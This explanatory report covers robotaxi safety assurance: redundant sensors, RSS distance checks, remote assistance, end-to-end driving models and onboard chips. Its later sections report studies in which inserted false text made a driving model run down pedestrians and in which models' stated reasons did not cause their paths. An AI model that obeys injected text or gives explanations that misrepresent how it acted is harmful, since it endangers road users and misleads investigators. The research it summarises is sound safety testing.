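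The benefit depends on keeping c, the common-cause share of failures, small, which is hard. In the van scene, a share of 5 percent makes joint failures 51 times as likely as they would be if the failures were independent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that camera and lidar errors should remain nearly independent even in fog, because cameras tend to miss objects while lidar tends to report false ones. That is plausible for fog, but strong light can leave both sensors without data.

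The direct way to measure dependence is to run both channels on the same encounters and count how often they fail together. Showing with 95 percent confidence that one channel fails less than once in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Showing at the same confidence that both fail together less than once in 100,000 encounters takes about 300,000 encounters without a joint failure, or 300 million miles at one encounter per 1,000 miles. Gottschalk and colleagues prove that measuring the correlation precisely enough to rely on independence takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

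Engineers can find some common causes with far less driving by creating faults on purpose. Possenti and colleagues have published a toolkit with 94 routines that corrupt recorded data (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each at four levels of severity. A developer can apply the same simulated weather to every sensor and check whether both channels fail to detect a pedestrian. Engineers can also list what the channels share, such as a processor, a power supply, a map or a set of labelling rules. These methods can show that two channels are dependent, but they cannot rule out a common cause that nobody thought to test.

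### A checker with a veto

A different kind of safeguard examines the planned path. The planner may be a large neural network that nobody can verify in full, but a small program can check each path against a few rules and order the vehicle to brake if the path breaks one. The best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed to express a driver's duty of care in mathematics. Its five rules are:

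1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, RSS calculates the shortest safe distance behind a vehicle moving in the same direction:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, d is zero. The symbols mean:

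- d: the gap between the front of the rear vehicle and the back of the front vehicle
- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear and front vehicles
- ρ: the response time of the rear vehicle
- a: the most the rear vehicle can accelerate during that time
- b_min: the least braking the rear vehicle will then apply
- b_max: the hardest braking to expect from the front vehicle

The first two terms give the distance the rear vehicle covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front vehicle's braking distance. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the rear vehicle may do anything during the response time, so the formula assumes the worst case, in which it accelerates as hard as the rule allows.

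If the robotaxi and the car ahead are both travelling at 40 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 7 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, then

d = 5.56 + 0.25 + 10.48 − 7.72 = 8.57 metres

When the gap becomes shorter than this, the robotaxi must make a "proper response" under RSS. It must start braking at 7 metres per second squared or harder within half a second, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a vehicle following this rule will never hit the one in front if the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of the rules for vehicles travelling in the same and opposite directions.

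The proof is only as reliable as the values in the formula. If worn tyres limit the robotaxi's braking to 4 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 16.4 metres, and a checker still set to 7 will approve a gap about half as long. Assuming the worst about every road user would avoid this problem but make normal driving impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to help set the values.

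The assumptions also affect how fast the vehicle may pass the van. For a stationary obstacle, the last term of the formula disappears and the safe distance is 16.3 metres. Under the same assumptions, the vehicle would have to slow to about 32 km/h beforehand to stop for a pedestrian who steps out 12 metres ahead. The fourth rule covers hidden road users, but under it the vehicle may disregard behaviour defined as unreasonable. In the original paper, the vehicle may assume that a pedestrian behind a parked car will not jump out in front of it. A robotaxi could therefore comply with RSS and still pass the van at 40 km/h.

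### What a checker misses

A checker such as RSS also needs accurate positions and speeds for other road users, as Weast notes. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the checker receives the same list of objects as the planner, the checker calculates that the road is clear and approves the path. In the Uber crash in Tempe, the software did not predict that the woman would be even partly in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. A checker using the same predictions would have been too late to prevent the crash.

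Mobileye applies RSS separately to each channel's world model, so the checker can stop the vehicle if either channel finds a danger. This protects less when both channels fail from the same cause. If 5 percent of failures have a common cause, as assumed earlier, the checker would fail to intervene in about 51 of every million van encounters. Another option is a simpler check for anything solid in the vehicle's path, whatever its label. The Cruise car in San Francisco braked just before hitting the pedestrian because it detected occupied space, even though it was classifying her only intermittently.

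A veto is also risky when the checker is wrong. Weast argues that braking for a false object is only uncomfortable as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that it can be dangerous at high speed with a car close behind. The second view is more realistic, because many drivers follow too closely. If the robotaxi brakes from 40 km/h, a driver behind who brakes equally hard one second later needs a gap of at least 11.1 metres.

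### When stopping is not safe

A vehicle has to achieve a minimal risk condition if a channel fails or it reaches the edge of its ODD. Where it should stop depends on the surroundings. Stopping in a quiet residential street may only delay traffic, but on a motorway another vehicle may hit it from behind. A driver approaching at 110 km/h who reacts after one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 97 metres to stop. A stationary vehicle can also block a junction, a railway crossing or an ambulance.

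Moving to a safer place to stop is also risky, because the vehicle has to find a gap in traffic and a clear shoulder while part of it may be broken. If the fault is in perception, the fallback needs sensors and software that work without the faulty part. Designers may also have to let a damaged vehicle continue slowly for a short distance when stopping at once would be more dangerous.

After a vehicle hits a person, it may be safer for it not to move, as the Cruise pullover showed. In the Santa Monica crash, a Waymo vehicle travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) hit a student and stopped in its lane almost immediately. NTSB investigators report that the student walked to the kerb and that a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the vehicle to the side of the road. Stopping in the lane was sensible because the vehicle could not reliably locate the student. On a motorway,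 the same stop could have led to a second crash.

### What remote staff can do

Remote staff often help a vehicle that has stopped or cannot determine how to proceed. In early 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these staff may do. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) says that staff at the truck company Aurora can give information or advice but cannot steer, brake or accelerate. If nobody answers a request for help, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

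Waymo's letter to the senator describes a similar division of work. An assistant may check whether the car is clean, answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. The ADS continues to drive and can reject the suggestion. Waymo has also developed a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a vehicle stopped in a fast lane next to a shoulder to move forward at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

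Tesla also allows remote driving, which SAE International distinguishes from remote assistance. According to the company's letter, its staff can take direct control as a last resort once the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

None of these workers could prevent the robotaxi from hitting the pedestrian beside the van. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines. At 40 km/h, the robotaxi travels 1.7 or 2.8 metres, respectively, before the message arrives. The worker then has to understand the scene and reply, so the whole exchange takes seconds, but the robotaxi covers the 12 metres to the pedestrian in 1.1 seconds.

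*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, lists average one-way delays of up to 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures, and a worst case of 500 milliseconds at May Mobility. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but found no established limit for remote assistance. Delay matters less when the remote operator only advises the vehicle, provided the vehicle checks whether the scene has changed before acting.

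Staffing is another limit. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* reports about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That may be enough if requests are rare and brief, and Waymo says its vehicles resolve most of them before an assistant replies. But if 5 percent of the fleet requested help at once, 70 assistants would have 150 requests to handle, and a long enough queue could contribute to a fleet-wide stoppage. All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot judge whether the staffing is adequate.

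Human advice can also turn a safe decision into an unsafe one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports, as a preliminary finding, that an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but the assistant answered "No" and the vehicle drove past. Nobody was hurt. The assistant worked in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff, which the senator's report criticises, does not explain the mistake.

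The companies say that their vehicles will reject unsafe advice, but a vehicle can do this only if it detects the danger itself. In Austin, the vehicle could have rejected the assistant's answer only if it had already had the information it requested in its query. Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* therefore argues that the vehicle and the remote assistant should be judged together. CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings* reports that an audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD confirmed in 2025 that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry best practice. But following good procedures does not show how often assistants give wrong answers or how often vehicles act on them. When the senator asked for details of crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part, Waymo declined to provide them in its letter, citing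 confidentiality.

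## Assuring end-to-end driving models

Checkers such as RSS and most perception tests use a list of the objects around the vehicle. Engineers train an end-to-end model as a whole to turn sensor data into a path, and the model need not produce such a list. How much anyone can trust that path depends first on how the model learned to drive.

### Learning by imitation

Developers usually begin by recording human drivers. Each example pairs the sensor data o with the path a that the driver then took. Training adjusts the driving policy π, the function that chooses a path, to lower the average squared distance between its paths and the drivers':

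(1/n) · Σ ‖π(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

An end-to-end driving model can be trained with the same supervised learning as a detector, except that it learns to output a path instead of bounding boxes. The training data needs little labelling because the path the human driver took serves as the correct answer, so the datasets can be huge. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on a driving model from NVIDIA, uses 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries.

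The recordings contain only situations that human drivers got into. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains that once the model controls the car, its small errors take it into situations that no recorded driver demonstrated, where it is likely to make further errors. For example, if the recorded drivers always pass parked vans with 1.5 metres to spare and the model steers slightly too close, the next camera image is a little unfamiliar. The model has no examples of how to recover, so its next steering error may be larger.

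A simple worst case shows how fast this grows. Suppose the model chooses a path ten times a second, and each choice has a probability ε of taking the car outside the recorded situations, after which every choice is wrong. Over T choices, the expected number of wrong ones is approximately

εT² / 2

With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per decision, a 10-second drive contains about five wrong choices, compared with 0.1 if errors did not lead to more errors. Doubling the drive to 20 seconds nearly quadruples the number. Real models recover from many small errors, but a low error on recorded data is still weak evidence of how a car will drive.

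Engineers test end-to-end driving models in two ways. In an open-loop test, the model proposes paths for recorded data, but its proposals never move the car. In a closed-loop test, each proposal moves the car and so changes the model's next input.

### Misleading cues

A policy can also match the recordings for the wrong reason, which researchers call causal confusion. When a person brakes for a pedestrian, the braking lasts a second or more, so in most examples of braking the car is already slowing down. A model that receives the car's recent speeds can learn to brake because the car is slowing, and ignore the pedestrian. It will do well on the recordings, but when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the robotaxi is travelling at a steady 40 km/h, the steady speed makes the model more likely to keep going.

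Extra information can make a driving policy worse. *DriveMLP* (2026) cites Diffusion Planner, a learned planner whose closed-loop performance fell by nearly 10 percentage points when it received more data about the car's own motion.

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) exposed such cues using pairs of short routes in CARLA that had the same location and traffic but differed in a single feature. When they removed the main warning sign from a construction site, the score of the model TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 out of 100. Another model, PlanT 2.0, fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the traffic cones and left the sign. Both models had apparently learned to change lanes in response to the familiar marker instead of the blocked lane.

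### Training on the model's own mistakes

One remedy is to train the model on situations that its own driving creates. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) compares several ways to do this. In DAgger, an expert supplies the right action wherever the model ends up, which takes a lot of manual work. Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with a formula that scores the model's driving in a simulator, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A third group lets the model drift in simulation and trains it to return towards the recorded path.

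Alpamayo-R1 learns by imitation first and by reinforcement learning afterwards. Part of its score judges the path, and written as a penalty it has three terms:

penalty = a · (distance from the human path)² + b · (1 if the path hits something, otherwise 0) + c · (jerk)

Jerk measures how abruptly the acceleration changes. Choosing the weights a, b and c is a safety decision. Suppose slowing beside a van adds 0.01 to the penalty and prevents one collision in 10,000 encounters. If b is 10, the expected collision penalty for not slowing is only 0.001 per encounter, so training favours driving past at full speed. Training favours slowing only when b exceeds 100.

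Hazard analysis can cover training choices. *UniSTPA* (2025) applies the hazard analysis method STPA to an end-to-end system, and its list of unsafe control actions includes training that favours fast cruising over safe merging from ramps. In *Alpamayo-R1*, adding a safety term to the other rewards cut the rate of close encounters from 6.2 to 3.7 percent.

A simulator limits what a driving model can learn from it. If the surrounding traffic only replays recorded movements, it does not react when the car brakes or swerves. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay and says the company trains and tests with traffic that responds.

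### What developers lose and gain

Engineers can require a separate detector to find 95 percent of pedestrians within some distance and then count the misses, but they can judge a pure end-to-end model only by the path it produces. If the car fails to slow for a pedestrian beside a van, the network may have missed the pedestrian, predicted that they would wait, or learned that drivers seldom brake there. Each explanation needs a different remedy, and engineers cannot tell from the path which is right.

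Developers also have fewer accepted methods for assuring end-to-end models. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, which has a co-author at the British developer Wayve, notes that validated standards for these systems are lacking. It proposes organising the evidence by stage of development and examining the people, tools, data, methods, measurements and organisation involved at each stage. This can show that a company worked carefully, but it doesn't replace measuring how often the car hits pedestrians. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most public evidence for these models consists of benchmark scores, and formal verification is much less developed.

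The main advantage of end-to-end models is that engineers no longer decide in advance which information perception passes on. A box labelled "pedestrian" leaves out that the person is running after a ball, while an end-to-end model can use anything in the image. It also needs fewer hand-written rules. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that the company used to prefer separate modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, which quotes him, also reports Wayve's argument that a single network adapts more easily to new cities.

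Engineers can restore part of the boundary between perception and planning by training the model to output detected objects as well as a path. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) takes obstacle detections and lane estimates from TransFuser++, an end-to-end model, and passes them to a separate safety layer. But the path may not depend on those detections. In one of Gerstenecker and colleagues' tests, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive at full speed. In another, it output the wrong orientation for a parked car but sometimes still steered around it. A test of the detections alone would have missed the planning error in the first case and failed the model in the second even when it avoided the car.

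### Closed-loop evidence for and against

NVIDIA tested its model in 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. The version that reasons in words left the road in 11 percent of them, compared with 17 percent for a version that only outputs a path. It had close encounters with other road users in 3 percent, compared with 4 percent for the path-only version, a difference well within the stated uncertainty. When NVIDIA excluded encounters in which another vehicle came up from behind, the two versions were nearly equal, at 0.87 and 0.86 km between events. The tests also excluded events in which the car was more than 4 metres from the recorded path, because the simulated images become unreliable there, so the results would omit large accumulated errors. NVIDIA has also driven the model on city streets, where it took 99 milliseconds to produce a path.

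Both versions are end-to-end, so the comparison is stronger evidence for reasoning in words than for end-to-end driving. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reports another improvement within the end-to-end approach. It uses perception outputs to guide training, so that the model is less affected by noise in the expert paths it imitates. This raised the success rate on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive to 48.64 percent, higher than the systems it was compared with, though more than half the routes were still unsuccessful.

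Gerstenecker and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of fragility. The table gives the percentage of routes completed successfully by each of five of the systems they tested.

| System | What it receives | Familiar routes | Altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Object positions from the simulator | 85.0 | 58.0 |
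| PDMLite-F2D | Simulator data, with hand-written rules | 97.0 | 95.3 |

To confirm that the routes were solvable, the researchers extended the rules in the last row to handle the new scenarios, using information that no real car has. That row therefore does not show that rules beat learning. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner, receives exact object positions, yet its success rate fell by 27 points. Separating perception from planning again would therefore not be enough, because a learned planner can fail even with perfect perception.

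The models coped better when they only had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, with the combined score of the four best learned systems falling by an average of 7.2 percent. They did worst when they needed new behaviour. SimLingo had collisions in 87 percent of cases where a group of pedestrians was walking along the lane. These are research models in a simplified simulator, so the numbers do not apply to commercial robotaxis, but the same kind of paired test would be useful for them.

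Waymo says it tried pure end-to-end driving and rejected it. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that such systems are "not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. He has more relevant experience than any academic group, but he gave no failure rates. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo favours benefit the company because of its head start over Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, which are developing end-to-end systems.

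### Do the stated reasons cause the driving?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is an end-to-end model built on a language model. In Alpamayo-R1, an encoder converts camera images into a form the language model can process. The language model writes a short explanation, for example that the car should move right to avoid construction barriers. A second network then uses the images, the car's recent motion and the explanation to produce a path of 64 points covering about the next six seconds.

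If the explanation determined the path, investigators could read why a car failed to brake, and a monitor could catch a bad reason before the car acted on it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually chose its path. A model's reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

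Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested faithfulness by keeping the images fixed and editing the explanation. They changed its meaning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved. Because any change of wording can move the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

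effect of meaning = movement after the edit − movement after a paraphrase

For Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, the largest effect averaged 0.64 metres, while blanking the cameras moved the path 3.28 metres, about five times as far. The meaning of the text mattered even less in two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, although they did need some text in place. Changing the meaning had an average of 3.26 percent of the effect of blanking the cameras, compared with 15.65 percent for deleting the text or replacing it with filler.

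Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited explanations matched the driving. In 155 scenes, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation described going left or right, but its path ended on that side in only 71, no better than chance. This may understate the agreement, since a car that moves left around a lorry can be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path. AutoVLA's path matched the direction in its explanation in 187 of 202 scenes, even though the text had little influence on the path. An explanation can therefore agree with the driving without causing it, probably because both depend on the same images.

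*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, found the same split in closed-loop tests. ORION's explanations usually agreed with its driving. Yet when the researchers inserted an explanation that made the car slow down, and then shuffled its words into nonsense, the nonsense had almost the same effect. Repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text, covering 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds when the text described a car ahead on a road that was actually empty.

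This responsiveness can be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted text saying the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Alpamayo-1.5 hit the pedestrian in all four trials. It hit a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in three of four trials, but always stopped for a car that filled the lane. Without the false text, it stopped every time. The half-hidden person beside the van is most like the pedestrian near the kerb, where weak visual evidence allows false text to determine what the car does.

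NVIDIA trained the model on real video, so CARLA's artificial images probably weakened its vision and exaggerated the influence of the text. Nguyen and colleagues treat the measured effects as an upper limit. The artificial images may partly explain why the effects look stronger than in Manalu and colleagues' tests on real recordings. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that the text had almost no influence in the VLAs it tested. Explanations calling for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration in the same scene led to nearly identical paths.

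Developers face a trade-off when a driving model generates text explanations of its actions. If the text controls the car's path, an invented reason can affect braking, but if it does not, the text is poor evidence of why the car acted.

Training can make a model's explanation agree with its planned path more easily than it can make the explanation reflect how the model chose that path. When NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo-R1 only for good explanations, the consistency between explanation and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for consistency raised it to 0.85, but AutoVLA shows that such agreement does not establish that the explanation caused the path. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic to check each step from the scene to the explanation to the path. Using it in training made a model 1.6 times as responsive to rare, altered scenes as a leading alternative. They acknowledge that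 a model could pass every check and still compute its path in a way its explanation does not describe. After a crash, investigators should therefore treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and test it by changing the scene or the text and running the model again.

### A safety case for SimLingo

Some VLAs also accept instructions in ordinary language, which creates new hazards. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa et al., 2026) presents reusable argument templates for such models, with SimLingo as the example. Its hazard analysis covers what could happen if the car received a dangerous instruction in each of nine situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. For example, a car told to reverse might obey without checking for a pedestrian behind it. The analysis also covers safe instructions, because a car that refused every instruction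 would not reach its destination.

The top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. This claim applies to a closed-loop system with a camera, driving in the CARLA simulator among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Supporting claims include that SimLingo processes camera information properly, reaches its destination, rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. Yu and colleagues provide one template for rejecting instructions and another for accepting them. Each template divides its claim by driving situation until the parts are small enough to support with evidence.

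The templates make it harder to forget a type of instruction, but they do not show that SimLingo is safe. The published case is partial and confined to simulation. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and malicious instructions, conflicting sensor data and uncertainty to future work. They also find that each instruction must be labelled safe or dangerous, and that the label depends on the context. If a passenger says "speed up" as the robotaxi approaches the van, the right label depends on whether someone is behind the van, which the car cannot see. The claim about camera information also needs much better evidence, given SimLingo's collisions with pedestrians walking in its lane.

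### Putting limits around a learned planner

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* predicts that practical systems will need a separate mechanism to monitor or limit the learned planner, and notes that developers can add one without giving up end-to-end training.

Waymo trains the parts of its driving model together but keeps objects and road layout as explicit outputs that software can check. A separate validation layer on the vehicle checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Unlike Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which uses a few fixed rules, this layer is based on AI, including reinforcement learning. It may handle situations that fixed rules would not, but it also needs its own evidence of safety. The model that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. If the layer has no other information about the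 scene, it could also miss a pedestrian who is missing from the model's features.

NVIDIA runs two complete systems side by side. An end-to-end system does the core driving, while a classical one adds redundancy and limits. NVIDIA describes the classical system as a safety-certified perception and planning stack, so it can detect a pedestrian that the end-to-end system missed. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* says the full design also includes a "policy and safety evaluator". The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses NVIDIA's software at Level 2, where a driver still supervises, so its record can't be used to judge how well the two systems would work without a driver's supervision.

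Tesla and Wayve give a single network more of the driving task, which leaves fewer points where separate software can check its output. If a classical system runs alongside the network, the developer must decide which takes priority when they disagree. Always giving the classical system priority sacrifices much of the flexibility in unusual scenes that justified the learned planner, but if the learned planner can sometimes override it, the developer needs evidence that it does so only when it is right.

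## Choosing and assuring the computer that runs the models

The detector, the planner and any software that checks the planner's paths all run on a computer inside the vehicle. If that computer is too slow, the robotaxi brakes late for the pedestrian beside the van even though the detector has found them. If it makes an arithmetic error, the pedestrian may be missing from the detector's output. A developer therefore needs a computer fast enough for the models, and evidence that its faults will rarely affect how the vehicle drives.

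### From graphics processors to inference chips

A neural network mostly multiplies inputs by weights, the adjustable numbers set during training, and adds up the results. A general-purpose processor does relatively few of these multiplications at a time. Graphics processors (GPUs), originally designed to colour many pixels at once, do thousands, so researchers adopted them for neural networks. Inference chips are built to run trained networks quickly and at low power, and they leave out much of what a GPU includes for other work.

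The main part of such a chip is a matrix unit, a grid of small circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion* describes the grids in AI4, the chip in Tesla's current cars. Each has 96 rows and 96 columns, which makes 9,216 circuits, and each circuit performs two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per clock tick. The chip has three grids and runs at 2.2 billion ticks a second:

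3 × 9,216 × 2 × 2.2 billion ≈ 122 trillion operations per second

Chip makers abbreviate trillions of operations per second to TOPS.

The grids sit idle when data doesn't reach them in time, so AI4 has 32 MiB of on-chip memory for each grid. Each grid reads 384 bytes from this memory per clock cycle, or about 2,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s) across three grids. The separate memory chips beside the processor supply only 224 GB/s, and reading from them takes more energy.

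Engineers usually train networks with 16 or 32 bits per number, but many networks still work well in low-precision arithmetic with 8 bits, and some with 4. Halving the number of bits halves the data the chip has to store and move, and allows smaller multiplying circuits.

These savings matter because the computer drains the vehicle's battery and produces heat that has to be removed. The label on the AI4 computer's housing implies that it draws up to 160 watts. NVIDIA's development computer for its DRIVE Thor chip draws 350 watts, so running it for 15 hours a day would use 5.25 kilowatt-hours. According to ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Waymo's own chip is designed to stay below 75 watts. The chip may have to work with coolant at 60°C after a car has stood in the Phoenix sun. Processors commonly slow down when they overheat, so poor cooling can delay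 braking.

DRIVE Thor still relies on a GPU, and Waymo's chip includes two for processing raw lidar and radar signals. A specialised chip is efficient because its designers have assumed what the models will look like, but the models can change within the life of a car. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a chip that runs both convolutional networks, the older standard for images, and the transformers used in newer models.

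A company that designs its own chip can match it to its own models. Tesla made AI5, the successor to its AI4 chip, smaller by dropping older circuits, Elon Musk said in remarks quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor*. Another reason to design a chip in-house is that software work can begin almost a year earlier than with a supplier's chip, an executive at the carmaker Rivian told Tech Brew (2025).

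### The main chips of 2025 and 2026

The table gives figures for a single chip unless it states otherwise. A dash marks a value missing from the specifications discussed below.

| Chip | Status in late 2026 | Claimed peak (TOPS) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Power | Safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla AI4 | On the road | 122 | 224 | 160 W for the computer | – |
| Tesla AI5 | Design finished, not yet in cars | 2,000–2,500 (reported) | 768–1,536 (estimated) | – | – |
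| NVIDIA Orin | On the road | 254 at 8 bits | 200–205 | – | ASIL D safety island |
| NVIDIA DRIVE Thor | Production boards available | 1,000 at 8 bits, 2,000 at 4 bits | 273 | 350 W for the development computer | Supports uses up to ASIL D |
| Mobileye EyeQ6 High | In the ID. Buzz robotaxi | 34 at 8 bits | – | – | – |
| Horizon Journey 6P | On the road | 560 | about 205 | – | ASIL D microcontroller |
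| Waymo sensor fusion chip | On the road without drivers | 160 at 8 bits, 80 at 16 bits | 160 or 273 | Under 75 W | – |
| NIO NX9031 | On the road | 1,000 | 546 | – | ASIL D |
| XPeng Turing | On the road | 750 | – | – | – |
| Rivian RAP1 | Reaches customers in 2027 | 800 at 8 bits | – | – | Separate real-time cores |

Waymo's chip has the most relevant service record, because it already runs in vehicles without a driver. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026) reports that each computer has two of the chips and that Waymo operates about 4,000 vehicles, though some may not have the newest computer. Both bandwidth figures in the table come from ServeTheHome's live account of Waymo's presentation.

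Tesla has repeatedly delayed AI5. Electrek (2026) reports that Musk had promised it in vehicles by the second half of 2025, and that the delay forced Tesla to launch its Cybercab with AI4. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that Samsung finished adapting the design to its factory in July 2026. *称三星已完成特斯拉AI5芯片流片，将采用2nm工艺在得州工厂量产* (ITHome, 2026) adds that the first AI5 chips will go into robots and data centres. Cars will first get an improved AI4 with twice the memory and about 10 percent more computing speed. *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Taiwanese report that large-scale use of AI5 in cars could slip to 2028.

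NVIDIA sells to many carmakers. NVIDIA (2025) gives the Thor specifications and says production boards are available through suppliers, while the NVIDIA Orin documents describe the older chip that Chinese carmakers use for comparison. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that one NX9031 replaces four Orins in NIO's cars, and that XPeng had shipped more than 200,000 Turing chips by March 2026 and equates each with three Orins. EVMagz lists four Turing chips, or 3,000 TOPS, for XPeng's intended Level 4 versions. XPeng has started producing a robotaxi with these chips and aims for fully autonomous service by 2027, according to S&P Global's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou*.

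Horizon Robotics, a Chinese supplier, sells a range of Journey 6 chips. 42HOW's *What Makes Horizon's Journey 6P Chip a Game Changer?* describes the fastest, the 6P. Gasgoo's *Horizon Robotics scores 67.6% YoY surge in H1 2025 revenue* (2025) identifies the 6P as the basis of Horizon's urban driving assistant. The assistant was in production cars by December 2025, according to ChinaEVHome's *Horizon Brings Single-Journey 6M-Based Urban ADAS to Production, Eyes Lower-Priced Models* (2025), but it leaves a driver in charge, so its time on the road is weaker evidence for driverless use.

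Mobileye puts four EyeQ6 High chips in its driverless system. The company expects its next chip, EyeQ7, to matter most from 2029, when it hopes to run robotaxis that need no remote staff to resolve difficulties. Flaherty's *Rivian develops its own silicon for self-driving* describes Rivian's RAP1 chip in detail. Lambert (2026) reported in *Rivian* that RAP1 was due in employees' cars in late 2026.

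### Why the headline numbers are not comparable

The figures in the TOPS column are not all measured on the same basis. In the same NVIDIA specification, Jetson Thor, a related chip for robots, is rated at 2,070, 1,035 and 517 trillion operations per second. The highest rating is for 4-bit numbers in a "sparse" network, where enough weights are zero, in the right pattern, for the chip to skip them. Without sparsity the 4-bit rating halves, and going from 4 to 8 bits halves it again. DRIVE Thor's ratings of 2,000 and 1,000 probably also assume skipped zeros, because they are so close to Jetson Thor's sparse ratings. If so, a network without those zeros could reach only about 500 TOPS at 8 bits on DRIVE Thor. A developer can create zeros by removing weights, but the changed network then needs new tests.

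Makers also differ in whether their figures cover one chip or a whole computer. Tech Brew quotes Rivian's chief executive describing a "1600 sparse TOPS inference chip", while Flaherty gives 800 TOPS per chip and two chips per computer. Waymo advertises more than 1,000 TOPS for its custom chips, but two chips at 160 TOPS each would deliver only 320. Neither Waymo's article nor ServeTheHome's explains the difference, which may come from lower precision, sparsity or the number of cores included.

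Comparisons between generations are also unclear. TrendForce's *Musk* (2025) puts AI5 at 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS, five times the speed of AI4, which would put AI4 at 400 to 500. SemiAnalysis puts AI4 at 122 TOPS per chip, or 243 for the two in each car. Elon Musk has also said the improvement is ten times, and 40 times "by some metrics". As of July 2026, Tesla had not disclosed AI5's peak speed in its specifications, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*.

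Even an agreed definition of TOPS would give only an upper limit, because a chip reaches its peak when every multiplying circuit is busy on every clock cycle. Real networks leave many of those circuits idle while they wait for data. Waymo argues that achieved performance matters more than TOPS. This is correct, although the company has an interest in saying so because its 8-bit rating is modest. A carmaker choosing a chip should run its own models on it and measure the delay.

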